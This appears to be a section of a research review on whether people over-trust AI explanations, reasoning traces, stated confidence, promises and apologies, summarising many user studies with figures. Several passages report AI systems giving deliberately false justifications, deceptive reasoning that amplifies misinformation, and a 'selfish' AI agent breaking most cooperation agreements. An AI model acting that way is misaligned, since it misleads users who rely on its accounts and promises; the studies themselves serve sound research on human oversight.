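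Ordinary assistants aren't usually trying to deceive anyone, so these results can't show how often explanations mislead people in practice. But a user who reads a confident defence of an unintentional mistake is in much the same position as the participants. Knowing about the subject didn't reliably protect them. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a summary of the research for general readers, adds that some people who were confident in their own knowledge were more influenced by the false explanations. Participants rated their own knowledge, and people who overrate what they know may feel no need to check.

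### Errors that show and errors that don't

Readers can spot some bad explanations without knowing anything about the subject, such as vaccines, because the reasons given don't bear on the claim. In the MIT experiment, deceptive explanations with this flaw had less effect.

Kim and colleagues found something similar with contradictions. Three of their twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that Brazil has more than two thirds of South America's population, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose naturally, so the two sets of questions may have differed in other ways.

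In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture, a short description of a social situation, and an AI's reasoning about whether someone in it had acted wrongly. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, made one step contradict another, or added a detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the description. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments.

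| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Most people caught the contradictions and invented details, but most overlooked the missing steps. Confident wording made errors a little harder to spot. These people had just been asked to look for errors, so people reading casually would presumably catch fewer of all three kinds. People who overlooked an error trusted the system about as much as people who had read sound reasoning (average ratings of 3.12 and 3.23), while those who noticed an error gave it an average of 1.99.

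People may not have withdrawn their trust only because they found a flaw, since their error reports also depended on the verdict. Half the verdicts disagreed with the labels in the collection of moral scenarios that the researchers used. When the reasoning was sound, 4% of people reported an error if the verdict matched the label, and 27% did if it didn't. Some of those 27% were arguably right, since something has gone wrong if sound-looking reasoning ends in a bad moral verdict. When the reasoning was flawed, people reported 55% of contradictions if the verdict matched and 82% if it didn't. Flawed reasoning therefore raised the rate of reported errors by about the same amount in both cases, 51 points with a matching verdict and 55 without. This suggests that disliking a conclusion made people readier to call any reasoning faulty, but not much better at finding contradictions.

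Missing steps may be less serious than the other two errors. People leave out what seems obvious in ordinary conversation, and some participants may have filled in the gap without feeling that anything was wrong. But missing steps are also the most common flaw in real reasoning of this kind. Park and colleagues had six models explain their judgements of 200 such scenarios, then used GPT-5.2 to look for errors. It found omissions in roughly 56% to 68% of the explanations, depending on the model.

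A reader could in principle have noticed the missing steps in this experiment by comparing the reasoning with the picture and the description. An influence that a model doesn't mention, like the hints in Young's experiment, is harder to catch, because the reasons the model does give can still form a consistent, relevant and complete argument.

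## Whether users believe accounts of reasoning and intention, and can predict the model from them

Asking people to predict a model's next answers gives some evidence of whether they believe the explanations it gives. People who believe an explanation should feel surer of their predictions, whether or not it makes those predictions more accurate. Experiments that only test whether people accept a model's answers don't show whether they believe the explanations that come with them.

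### Predicting GPT-4 before and after reading its explanation

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models often, to predict GPT-4's answers. Participants saw a yes-or-no question, the answer a "robot" (GPT-4) had given, and a follow-up question. They guessed how the robot would answer the follow-up, whether or not they agreed with it, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and wrote a short note on how they had decided. Later they repeated the same items with GPT-4's explanation of its first answer included.

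In one item, GPT-4 was asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and it answered no. It explained that Oscars have the wrong shape and weight, that they are awards for acting, not targets, and that the game would probably damage them. The follow-up question was whether the Oscars could replace the pins if someone modified them to match standard pins in size, shape and weight. That would fix only the first problem. A reader who thinks shape and weight decided the first answer should predict a yes to the follow-up, while one who thinks the purpose of an Oscar decided it should predict a no. The explanation doesn't show which reason mattered more to GPT-4's answer, or whether either affected it.

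With the explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct guesses in 700, which could easily be chance. Hong and Roth write in their abstract that explanations "consistently improve" accuracy for people as well as for models, which overstates the result for people.

These figures are about as close as any experiment has come to showing over-trust in an account. People felt they had learned how GPT-4 would behave, but they had learned very little. The explanations may not be the only reason confidence rose, though, because everyone saw them after practising the task and thinking about each item once. No group did the task twice without explanations, and such a group might also have grown more confident.

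The instructions may also have contributed. One passage described the explanation as the robot's reasoning for the follow-up question. But in the bowling item, the text explains the first answer and ends with "So the answer is no." Anyone who took the instructions literally would have thought the text gave the answer they had to guess. Finally, a confidence rating of 4.38 out of 5 doesn't translate into a percentage, so the results show that confidence diverged from accuracy but not by how much.

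### Seven kinds of follow-up question

Hong and Roth used seven sets of follow-up questions. Three language models wrote one set each, and the researchers made each of the other four by changing the original question in a particular way. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses, and each figure is based on 100 guesses.

| Follow-up question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
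| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Changes a condition ("If the Oscars were modified…") | 36% | 40% |
| Adds a relevant fact | 76% | 82% |
| Swaps a key word for a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Changes a quantity (such as "all" to "some") | 82% | 84% |

Each of these changes could be due to chance. The differences between the rows are much larger. People did well when the follow-up was close to the original, and many of them assumed that GPT-4 would give the same answer again. When a condition changed, as in the bowling item, they did worse than random guessing, with or without the explanation. One participant, asked whether a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800, noted that the explanation held only if "all conditions align" and couldn't tell what GPT-4 would do if they didn't.

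The participants' notes show that some of them read an explanation as a statement of the standards GPT-4 applies. For example, one explanation mentioned American programmes that give eligible pupils free or cheaper lunches, and a participant used this to predict GPT-4's answer to a question about how many pupils are guaranteed lunch. Hong and Roth found that this approach helps when the model actually applies the standard it has stated.

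A persuasive detail can also lead people to abandon a correct guess. Hong and Roth illustrate this with another participant, who read a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

Language models also did the task. They could decline to guess, but each refusal counted as a wrong answer. When GPT-4.1 predicted GPT-4's answers to questions GPT-4 had written, step-by-step explanations raised its score from 66.0% to 80.9%, a far bigger gain than people made. Most of the gain came because the explanations led GPT-4.1 to guess more often, much as they made people more confident. With explanations, it attempted 91.9% of the questions, up from 76.8%, but its accuracy on those it attempted rose only from 86.0% to 88.1%.

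A model's predictions matched the participants' predictions only about 60% of the time. The gains that model predictors made in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* are therefore weak evidence that people would gain as much.

### Working out which steps mattered

A reasoning trace gives the reader far more detail than a short explanation, but most people still can't tell which parts of it mattered. Participants barely beat chance when Levy and colleagues asked them to pick the earlier step that a later step depended on.

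In the problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The later step in the trace is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Most readers would probably think it came from the earlier sentence that gives the distance. When the researchers deleted that sentence, the model still wrote essentially the same step, perhaps because the distance is also in the problem. When they deleted "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," the model instead began a sentence about what it should find first.

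A later step in a model's reasoning can depend on a filler phrase, but readers naturally look for an earlier step that justifies it. The instructions explained exactly what to look for, and each question showed how the later step would change, but the best of the 80 participants scored only 48%. Education, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no measurable difference, and people who expected to do well did no better than anyone else.

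On half of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same step, but that step was correct only 40% of the time. So people seem to share assumptions about how the trace works, and those assumptions are often wrong. Accuracy also depended on the model. Participants scored 37.8% on traces from DeepSeek R1 and 20.9%, below chance, on traces from Qwen 3.

Deleting one sentence at a time is a narrow test, because a fact stated twice will look unimportant. Someone could fail the test and still follow the mathematics. Even so, the result is evidence against reading a trace as a record of which thought led to which.

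Even better readers might not be able to tell which steps in a model's reasoning mattered. Du and colleagues asked language models to pick out the steps that had changed a model's chance of reaching its final answer. Capable models beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score that the noise in the measurements allowed. Special training brought a model close to that limit when the final answer was wrong, but not when the answer was right. The text probably leaves out some of what a reader would need to know.

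### Explanations that are false on purpose

None of these experiments asked people to tell a genuine account from a false one. An early attempt at this was *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024), in which 99 people imagined being news reporters who were using AI to choose headlines. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 supplied the suggestions in eleven styles. Some suggestions came with a justification, and some with one that the researchers had told the model to make false. In one style, the assistant gave no reason and only claimed to have thought carefully.

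When participants rated each response by itself, their agreement with "I trust this assistant" averaged close to 4 out of 5, with no significant difference between the styles. Clear differences appeared when they then ranked responses side by side. They placed the deliberately false justifications below the ordinary ones but above the bare claim of careful thought.

Sharma and colleagues infer that people are poor at catching deception when they have nothing to compare it with, but their experiment can't quite support this. Participants had no way of knowing how a model had chosen a headline, so they could judge only how a justification sounded. A model told to invent a false reason may produce a strange one, which people notice more easily next to a sensible alternative. The researchers also acknowledge that they had no evidence that the ordinary justifications were faithful. Finally, participants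 rated their trust in the assistant, which is different from believing its explanation.

Participants ranked the claim to have thought carefully low, which gives some support to the view that people discount what machines say about themselves. A few said such claims made them trust a response less. Participants gave more credit to a specific reason, even when it was false. The first set of ratings is closer to ordinary use, since people usually see one response at a time.

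More recent work hasn't tested whether people believe these accounts. Two studies, one by Hong and Roth and one by Levy and colleagues, instead tested whether people could use them.

### Promises from a machine

There is even less evidence about stated intentions. Most of it comes from economic games in which an AI says what it will do and then does it or doesn't. Experiments on everyday cases are very scarce, and none of those described here covers an assistant that promises to leave a file alone, denies that it is biased or describes its motives.

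The usual game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. In one version, each player earns 30 points if both cooperate and 17 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 37. Before choosing, players can promise to cooperate, but their promises aren't binding.

*Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,152 people. Each participant played several rounds, each with a new partner of the same kind, and exchanged messages with that partner before choosing whether to cooperate. Participants knew when they were playing a machine. The researchers gave each AI agent one of three characters, and all three kinds of agent reached an agreement to cooperate at least about 80% of the time.

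| Partner | Agreements the partner broke | Agreements the participant broke |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 45.2% | 45.2% |
| Fair AI | 9.6% | 56.8% |
| Cooperative AI | 0% | 68.2% |
| Selfish AI | 71.7% | 79.2% |

People broke the most agreements with the selfish AI, which suggests that they learned from how earlier partners of that kind had behaved. But breaking an agreement isn't a sign of disbelief, because defecting in a single round earns more whatever the partner does, and earns the most against a partner who is certain to cooperate. The cooperative AI kept every promise, and participants rated it more trustworthy than people in the all-human games rated their partners. They still cooperated with it less than people cooperated with each other, so they seem to have believed it and taken advantage of it.

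Cooperation is a better sign of belief when the same two players meet repeatedly, because cheating a cooperative partner now can lose a player points later. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) used a repeated game with 234 people, most of whom played against GPT-5.2. After every round there was an 80% chance of another. People who couldn't talk to GPT-5.2 cooperated in 49% of rounds. A single chat before the game raised this to 84%, and a chat before every round raised it to 85%.

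GPT-5.2 began by cooperating in roughly nine out of ten games or more, whether or not it could chat. Chat therefore made much more difference to people's behaviour than to the model's opening moves. People who believed the model were mostly right to, and those who never heard from it seem to have trusted it too little. But belief may not explain all of the increase in people's cooperation, because the chat also let people commit themselves, and the group without chat played at a different university.

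Participants may also have watched the AI less closely than they would have a person. When they could chat before every round, an estimated 40% played as if they would cooperate with the AI whatever it did, compared with 15% of those playing another person. This difference falls just short of statistical significance, and GPT-5.2 defected so rarely that people had few chances to show how they would react. If the difference is real, such players would be slow to respond to an AI that began breaking its word. The experiment can't show whether participants would have recognized a false promise, because GPT-5.2 seldom made one.

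Anwar and Georgalos also cite an experiment in which people believed each AI-written promise less than a human-written one. But they encountered more AI-written promises, and overall trust was about the same.

### Judging a promise by what happens next

People are not especially good at judging each other's promises. *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Chen and Houser in which observers could tell a promise from empty talk, but overestimated how often people keep promises and couldn't reliably identify which ones people would break. If users judge an assistant's promises as they would a colleague's, they may overestimate how often it keeps them too.

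Zhang and colleagues studied the reverse case, in which language models predicted what people would do. In a repeated game, 42 people could talk to an AI partner before each decision. Eight models predicted those decisions, first from the players' past choices alone and then with the conversation added. On rounds where the person had announced a decision, adding the conversation barely changed overall accuracy (73% to 74%). But accuracy rose from 76% to 95% when people kept their word and fell from 65% to 17% when they broke it. Experiments on whether users believe assistants' promises would also need to separate kept promises from broken ones.

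A promise is also harder to check than an answer, because when an assistant promises to leave a file alone, the user has nothing to look up yet. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating models' explanations as arguments that people can evaluate, rather than as faithful accounts of the model's reasoning. That advice is sensible for explanations, but a promise contains no argument to evaluate, so the user can only consider how the assistant has behaved before.

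Later behaviour is limited evidence of whether the assistant meant what it said. If the file is intact, the assistant may never have needed to touch it. If the file has changed, the user knows that the statement was false but not why. The model may have lost track of its promise during a long task, another program may have overwritten the file, or the promise may never have influenced what the model did. A long record is more useful than a single case. If an assistant has made this promise a thousand times and broken it twice, a user can reasonably rely on it in similar tasks, whether or not the model has anything that could be called an intention. Few users have such a record, although a developer could compile one.

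Conditional promises take longer to test. A user can't check "I'll tell you if I can't open a file" until a file fails to open. In the games that Anwar and Georgalos ran, players who said they would cooperate as long as their partner cooperated kept their word at least 94% of the time. When a partner defected, players carried out only half of their threats to punish the defection, and nobody could have seen this difference while both sides cooperated.

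In ordinary use, users may never get to test an assistant's denial of bias. If an assistant says that applicants' names did not affect its ranking, nothing it does next will show whether this is true. The employer would have to swap the names and run the ranking many times, as Matton and colleagues did with the sexes of two candidates for a nursing job. Even if the ranking never changed, that would show only that the names had no effect, and the reasons the assistant did give could still be wrong.

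## How users weigh stated uncertainty

An assistant's stated confidence allows a more direct test of over-trust than any other kind of self-description, because researchers can compare it both with how often the assistant's answers are right and with what users believe after reading them.

### From a probability to a belief

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. If a question has four options, A to D, researchers can read off the probabilities of the four letters and rescale them to add up to 100%. The model might put 70% on B. Chat assistants don't normally show this figure, so users have to judge whether B is right from ordinary text, such as "I'm fairly sure it's B".

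A user's confidence in an answer can differ from the model's accuracy for three reasons. The model may be right only half the time when it gives an answer a 70% probability. Its words may not match its probability, as when it gives answer B a 45% probability but explains B without expressing any doubt. The user may also take "fairly sure" to mean 95%, or skip over the phrase.

Asking the model for a number doesn't solve the problem, because the number is also generated text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) cites research in which such numbers were less accurate than the model's underlying probabilities. Some recent models can even do worse than an even split. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models gave a probability for each of three options. Their average probability for the correct option ranged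 from 25% (DeepSeek V4) to 61% (Gemini 3.1 Pro), compared with 33% for an even split. However, guessing a writer's age is an unusual task, and models may judge their own answers better on other tasks.

The usual summary of how far stated confidence is from the truth is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, find the difference between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the differences, giving larger groups more weight:

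calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |average confidence − share right|)

In an invented example, an assistant gives 100 answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 20 points |
| 60% | 50 | 25 | 50% | 10 points |

The assistant's calibration error is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10, or 15 percentage points. Since 60 of the 100 answers are right, an assistant that labeled every answer "60% sure" would have a calibration error of zero, but its users would still not know which 40 to reject. So besides being well calibrated, the assistant has to sound less sure when it is wrong.

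### How sure readers are of ordinary answers

Steyvers and colleagues compared models' internal probabilities with readers' beliefs. In their first experiment, 122 people saw questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

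The table shows how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer was given higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| | Model's internal probability | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
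| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities contained a good deal of information about which answers were wrong, but very little of it reached the readers. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. The overestimate may differ in size in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and between 37% and 50% of the answers were wrong. This choice of questions is a weaker explanation for readers' difficulty telling right answers from wrong ones, since the models' own probabilities distinguished them much better on the same questions.

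The way the models produced their explanations may be partly responsible. They wrote each multiple-choice explanation in response to a second request, after choosing an answer. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that once a model has chosen an answer, it writes text that makes that answer look likely, much as people talk up a choice they have already made.

A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of GPT-3.5's explanations. The long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third kind, about nine words long, gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Their average score for telling them apart was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word statements.

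### Matching the words to the probability

The second experiment also varied the certainty expressed in the models' answers. The researchers told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of their internal probabilities. Readers' confidence rose clearly with each step for all three models. This is strong evidence that people don't ignore a machine's statements about itself.

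Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal probability. They tested this without running a new experiment, by keeping only the judgements in which the wording a participant happened to see suited the model's probability. In this filtered data, readers' estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones better than in the first experiment. People who always saw matched wording might react differently, for example by learning over 40 questions that "not sure" was a useful warning.

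Matched wording did not help participants answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. They gave the model's answer in 82% of cases and mostly lacked the knowledge to improve on it. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is more useful to someone who can look it up or ask an expert, and the experiment didn't include either option.

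Instructing a model to sound unsure can also produce bad reasons for doubt. In one question, a moving cart hits a stationary one and sticks to it, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that the two carts then have the same velocity. When told to be unsure, it wrote that they might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A reader who followed this reasoning would have doubted a correct answer because of a false objection produced by the instruction.

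### Doubt in the first person

Some of the researchers who ran the experiment with Theta, the fictional assistant, had earlier tested how people respond to stated doubt. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions, with or without answers from a fictional search engine that used a language model. When the search engine expressed doubt in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but...", participants had less confidence in it, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. An exploratory analysis suggested that they did better because they accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some.

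Impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. A significant result for first-person doubt and a non-significant one for impersonal doubt don't show that the two wordings differ. If people treat assistants as speakers, though, impersonal doubt should have a weaker effect, because only the first-person version sounds like someone reporting on their own mind.

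Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured this in a simulated trivia task by varying the phrase that began each answer. People relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". They relied on 80% of answers that began "I'm pretty certain it's" but only 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's", which is less than the 68% for "I would answer it's", a phrase that states no confidence. The percentages are all multiples of four, as they would be if each came from about 25 judgements, so some of these differences may be chance. Still, a developer who chose "pretty sure" to reassure users might make them rely on the answer less.

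Most of these phrases express doubt about an answer. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested statements about the reasoning itself. They showed 68 people answers to factual questions, each followed by a few steps of reasoning. The reasoning ended with a sentence expressing confidence in it ("I am confident in my reasoning"), a sentence expressing doubt about it, or neither.

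| Final sentence | Answers accepted | Trust in the information (1–5) | Confidence in own decision (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 96% | 4.14 | 5.96 |
| None | 91% | 3.97 | 5.59 |
| Doubtful | 84% | 3.75 | 5.31 |

One sentence at the end of the reasoning therefore changed the share of answers people accepted by 12 percentage points. Sun and colleagues also put a mistake into half of the reasoning, such as placing Miami in California, which reduced acceptance from 94% to 86%. The final sentence had about as much influence as a real error, although it was unrelated to whether the reasoning was sound.

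Paying attention to the sentence couldn't have helped anyone, because each kind appeared equally often with sound and flawed reasoning. It may even have led readers to reject correct answers because of a doubtful sentence. In the Miami example, the answer is correct with either version of the reasoning, since Miami is not on the West Coast.

### Doubt about words, steps and whole answers

A long answer may be reliable in some places and unreliable in others, which a single sentence of doubt can't show. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three levels of detail in uncertainty cues. Its 192 participants received eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty cues, and another saw a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against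 the answer, with a score for each argument, and a fourth saw uncertain words highlighted in red. Everyone could open links to sources or search the web.

| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | Participants' answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 | 61.7% |
| Each argument | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 | 64.6% |
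| Individual words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 | 64.8% |

None of the cues made people more accurate. Highlighting words raised acceptance of right and wrong answers by about six points each. The highlights were based on the probability of each word, which partly reflects a choice between phrasings. A word can have a low probability because "severe" and "serious" would both fit, even when the model is confident of the medical fact, and a false dosage can have a high probability. When little of the page was red, readers may also have assumed the rest was reliable.

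People checked less when they saw scores for individual arguments. They opened links on an estimated 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for people who saw no cues. They were also less sure of their own answers, which would normally be a reason to check more. One participant said the tool seemed to "summarize all key information". Reading the diagram may have felt like checking, although the same model had written both the arguments and their scores.

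The remaining checks were better targeted at the model's mistakes. People who saw argument scores searched the web on about 34% of questions when the model was wrong and 16% when it was right. This difference was significant, and the group without cues didn't show it. This may be why their accuracy didn't suffer when they saw the scores. Villavicencio and colleagues did not select answers for how well the scores tracked mistakes, and they point out that such scores are often too high when the model is wrong. Their study is therefore a fair test of the cues developers can easily produce, but it doesn't show what good cues could do.

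Explaining a system's uncertainty doesn't necessarily make it more useful to users. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compared explanations of why a system was uncertain about a claim with explanations of its verdict, and found no differences in how the two groups of participants used the system. Participants could read the evidence themselves, which may have mattered more than either explanation. One participant called some of the explanations "very contradictory and confused".

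Users may need help deciding what to do about uncertainty in an answer, as well as noticing it. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that ranks the uncertain parts of a long answer, explains why each might be wrong and suggests what to do about it. In a test, 18 people with limited resources for checking checked answers more efficiently with the tool than with confidence cues alone, and found the work less demanding.

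### What people take "confidence" to mean

People can interpret the same confidence score differently. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people who used AI at least weekly. Some took a confidence percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One person thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Several people switched between interpretations during their interviews.

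These interpretations lead to different behaviour. If a chatbot gives a drug dose with 85% confidence, a user who takes this to mean a 15% chance of error should look the dose up, but one who thinks it means the chatbot has checked the dose might not bother.

In a survey of 1,000 American AI users, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health advice. Yet asking the chatbot how confident it was was among the least common ways they checked an answer. They more often looked online or at the sources it gave.

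Warren and colleagues then showed each of 5,151 people one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or a blood pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and most people also saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label or a percentage.

High confidence, compared with low, raised the average rating of the answer's accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77 out of 5. Where the chatbot gave a percentage, high meant 85% and low meant 30%. Taken literally, 30% means the answer is probably wrong, so a difference of 0.15 points is tiny. Whether the answer was right made about as little difference, even though the wrong advice included watering a snake plant every day and taking several times the normal dose of a drug.

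This result fits the discounting view much better than the result from Steyvers and colleagues does. One likely reason is that participants in that study judged 40 answers, some worded confidently and others with doubt, while people who see a single label have nothing to compare it with. Similarly, in the headline experiment by Sharma and colleagues, clear differences between explanations appeared only when participants ranked them side by side. Steyvers and colleagues also put the doubt at the start of the explanation and asked participants directly for the chance that the answer was right.

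After collecting the first ratings, Warren and colleagues told participants whether the answer was correct. The type of indicator then no longer affected trust, and the difference in trust between right and wrong answers became very large. This makes sense, because an indicator is of little use once people know the result. But outside an experiment, users aren't told straight away that an answer was wrong, so the small early effect is the one that influences their decisions. The comparison between indicator types also pooled high and low confidence within each type that showed a confidence level. When the researchers compared the two levels, trust had fallen slightly more among people who saw high confidence (0.57 points) than among those who saw low confidence (0.41 points).

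### Probabilities compared with explanations

A bare probability might serve users better than a fluent explanation that hides a model's doubt. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* with 100 students, who each solved ten visual puzzles by working out the missing picture in a pattern. An AI was right on six of the ten. They then ran a similar experiment with 80 students and LSAT logic problems. Each group had 20 students, and the table shows the groups that saw explanations or probabilities. Correcting an error meant rejecting the AI's wrong answer and finding the right one.

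| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Visual puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| LSAT problems | Explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| LSAT problems | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% |

On the visual puzzles, people who saw probabilities corrected more than twice as many errors. However, the differences in error correction across the four groups with AI help were not quite statistically significant (p = .055). The explanations and probabilities also came from different AIs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations, while DCNet, a network trained on this kind of puzzle, produced the probabilities, and DCNet's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

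On the LSAT problems, the explanations did better than the probabilities, and both came from the same model. This result also needs to be replicated. The paper reports the same test statistic for error correction and for overall accuracy, so one is probably a copying mistake. In the larger experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, summaries of GPT-5's reasoning did not improve scores on similar problems.

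Cohen and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the reversal. On the visual puzzles, the AI often spread its probability over several options, but on the LSAT problems it frequently gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. A reader who took those numbers seriously would have been misled. The two experiments differed in so many other ways that they can't show how much this mattered.

Even when probabilities are informative, people may not make full use of them. Cohen and colleagues applied a simple rule to the students' answers to the visual puzzles. It used the AI's answer when the AI gave its first choice a much higher probability than its second, and the student's answer otherwise. The rule scored 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the students who had seen the same probabilities. The researchers devised the rule after the experiment, which may have inflated its score, but the result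 suggests that the students did not use all the useful information they were shown.

Users may not notice when an AI's stated confidence is misleading. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports an experiment in which most of the 126 participants couldn't tell whether an AI's confidence scores were well calibrated. They relied too much on an overconfident AI and too little on an underconfident one. Miscalibration is hard to detect from experience. Suppose an assistant is right 75% of the time when it claims to be 90% sure. A user who checks 20 of those answers still has about a one in eleven chance of finding at least 18 correct, which would make the claim look justified.

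## How users respond to apologies and self-corrections

When a user points out a mistake, a chat assistant usually apologises and offers a new answer. If the user believes that the assistant understands what went wrong, regrets it and will do better, they might trust it as much as they did before the mistake, or more.

### What an apology conveys and what an assistant can back up

If a colleague gives you the wrong deadline and you miss the right one, a good apology would involve admitting that the date was wrong, accepting the blame, showing regret and committing to check dates in future. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) starts from the philosopher Nick Smith's list of twelve such features. Smith treats the full list as an ideal, and most real apologies fall short of it. A recorded apology for the delay while you're on hold has almost none of the features, and Magnus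 and colleagues call an apology like that "rote".

An assistant does best at acknowledging the facts, because the user can check them, but even an acknowledgement can be empty. One user opened a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by saying that a wrong answer "the other day" had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry and wanted to make things right, but it couldn't identify the answer it was apologising for and asked what the topic had been.

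Expressions of responsibility and regret are harder for an assistant to back up. The company behind it can pay compensation or fix the product, but the assistant usually can't. Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots also lack the beliefs, intentions and moral agency that a real apology requires. Some philosophers think language models may have something like beliefs, but a user deciding whether to rely on an assistant can mostly leave that dispute aside, because the decision depends on whether the assistant will make the same mistake again.

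When an assistant apologises, the exchange becomes part of the text that the model works from for the rest of the conversation. An assistant that has just apologised for using American dates may well use British ones in its next few replies. But apologising does not retrain the model, and many assistants start a new conversation without the earlier text. Some carry information over from earlier chats, but Magnus and colleagues point out that free versions may lack this feature and that users may not know whether they have it.

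Chatbots tend to apologise whenever a user complains, whether or not the complaint is justified, so users can't tell from an apology whether the answer was wrong. Magnus and colleagues suggest that assistants could make apologies informative by declining to apologise for correct answers, apologising more strongly for more serious mistakes, and giving a credible signal that they will avoid similar ones.

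### Which apologies people prefer

Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, asked 162 people to choose between apologies in three imagined conversations. In each, a user called Alice noticed a chatbot's mistake. The chatbot had given a reservation time that seemed to be in the wrong time zone, suggested nursing or teaching after Alice said she liked problem-solving, or cited an article that didn't exist.

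The researchers wrote three apologies for each mistake. The bare one was just "I'm sorry". The explanatory one added a cause, such as a failure to account for the time difference. The empathic one described the harm, such as the time a researcher might waste on an invented article. The same corrected answer followed all three, and participants compared every pair.

For the reservation, people preferred the explanatory apology, followed by the empathic one and then the bare one. For the career advice, they preferred the empathic apology to the other two, which did about equally well. For the invented article, none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

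About half of those who chose an explanatory apology said they appreciated the explanation, but only 4.5% said it made the chatbot seem more trustworthy. Among those who rejected one, 12% complained that the chatbot was making excuses or shifting blame. Some participants reacted this way to the career advice, where the chatbot blamed stereotypes in its training data.

When Ashktorab and colleagues asked people for their views of chatbots in general, about 66% described them as lacking human qualities such as emotions or consciousness. The bare apology still came last in the overall ranking, and people who attributed less agency to chatbots were somewhat more likely to choose the empathic apology. People can like a chatbot to sound sorry while denying that it has feelings, so preferring a sympathetic tone doesn't necessarily mean believing in the sympathy.

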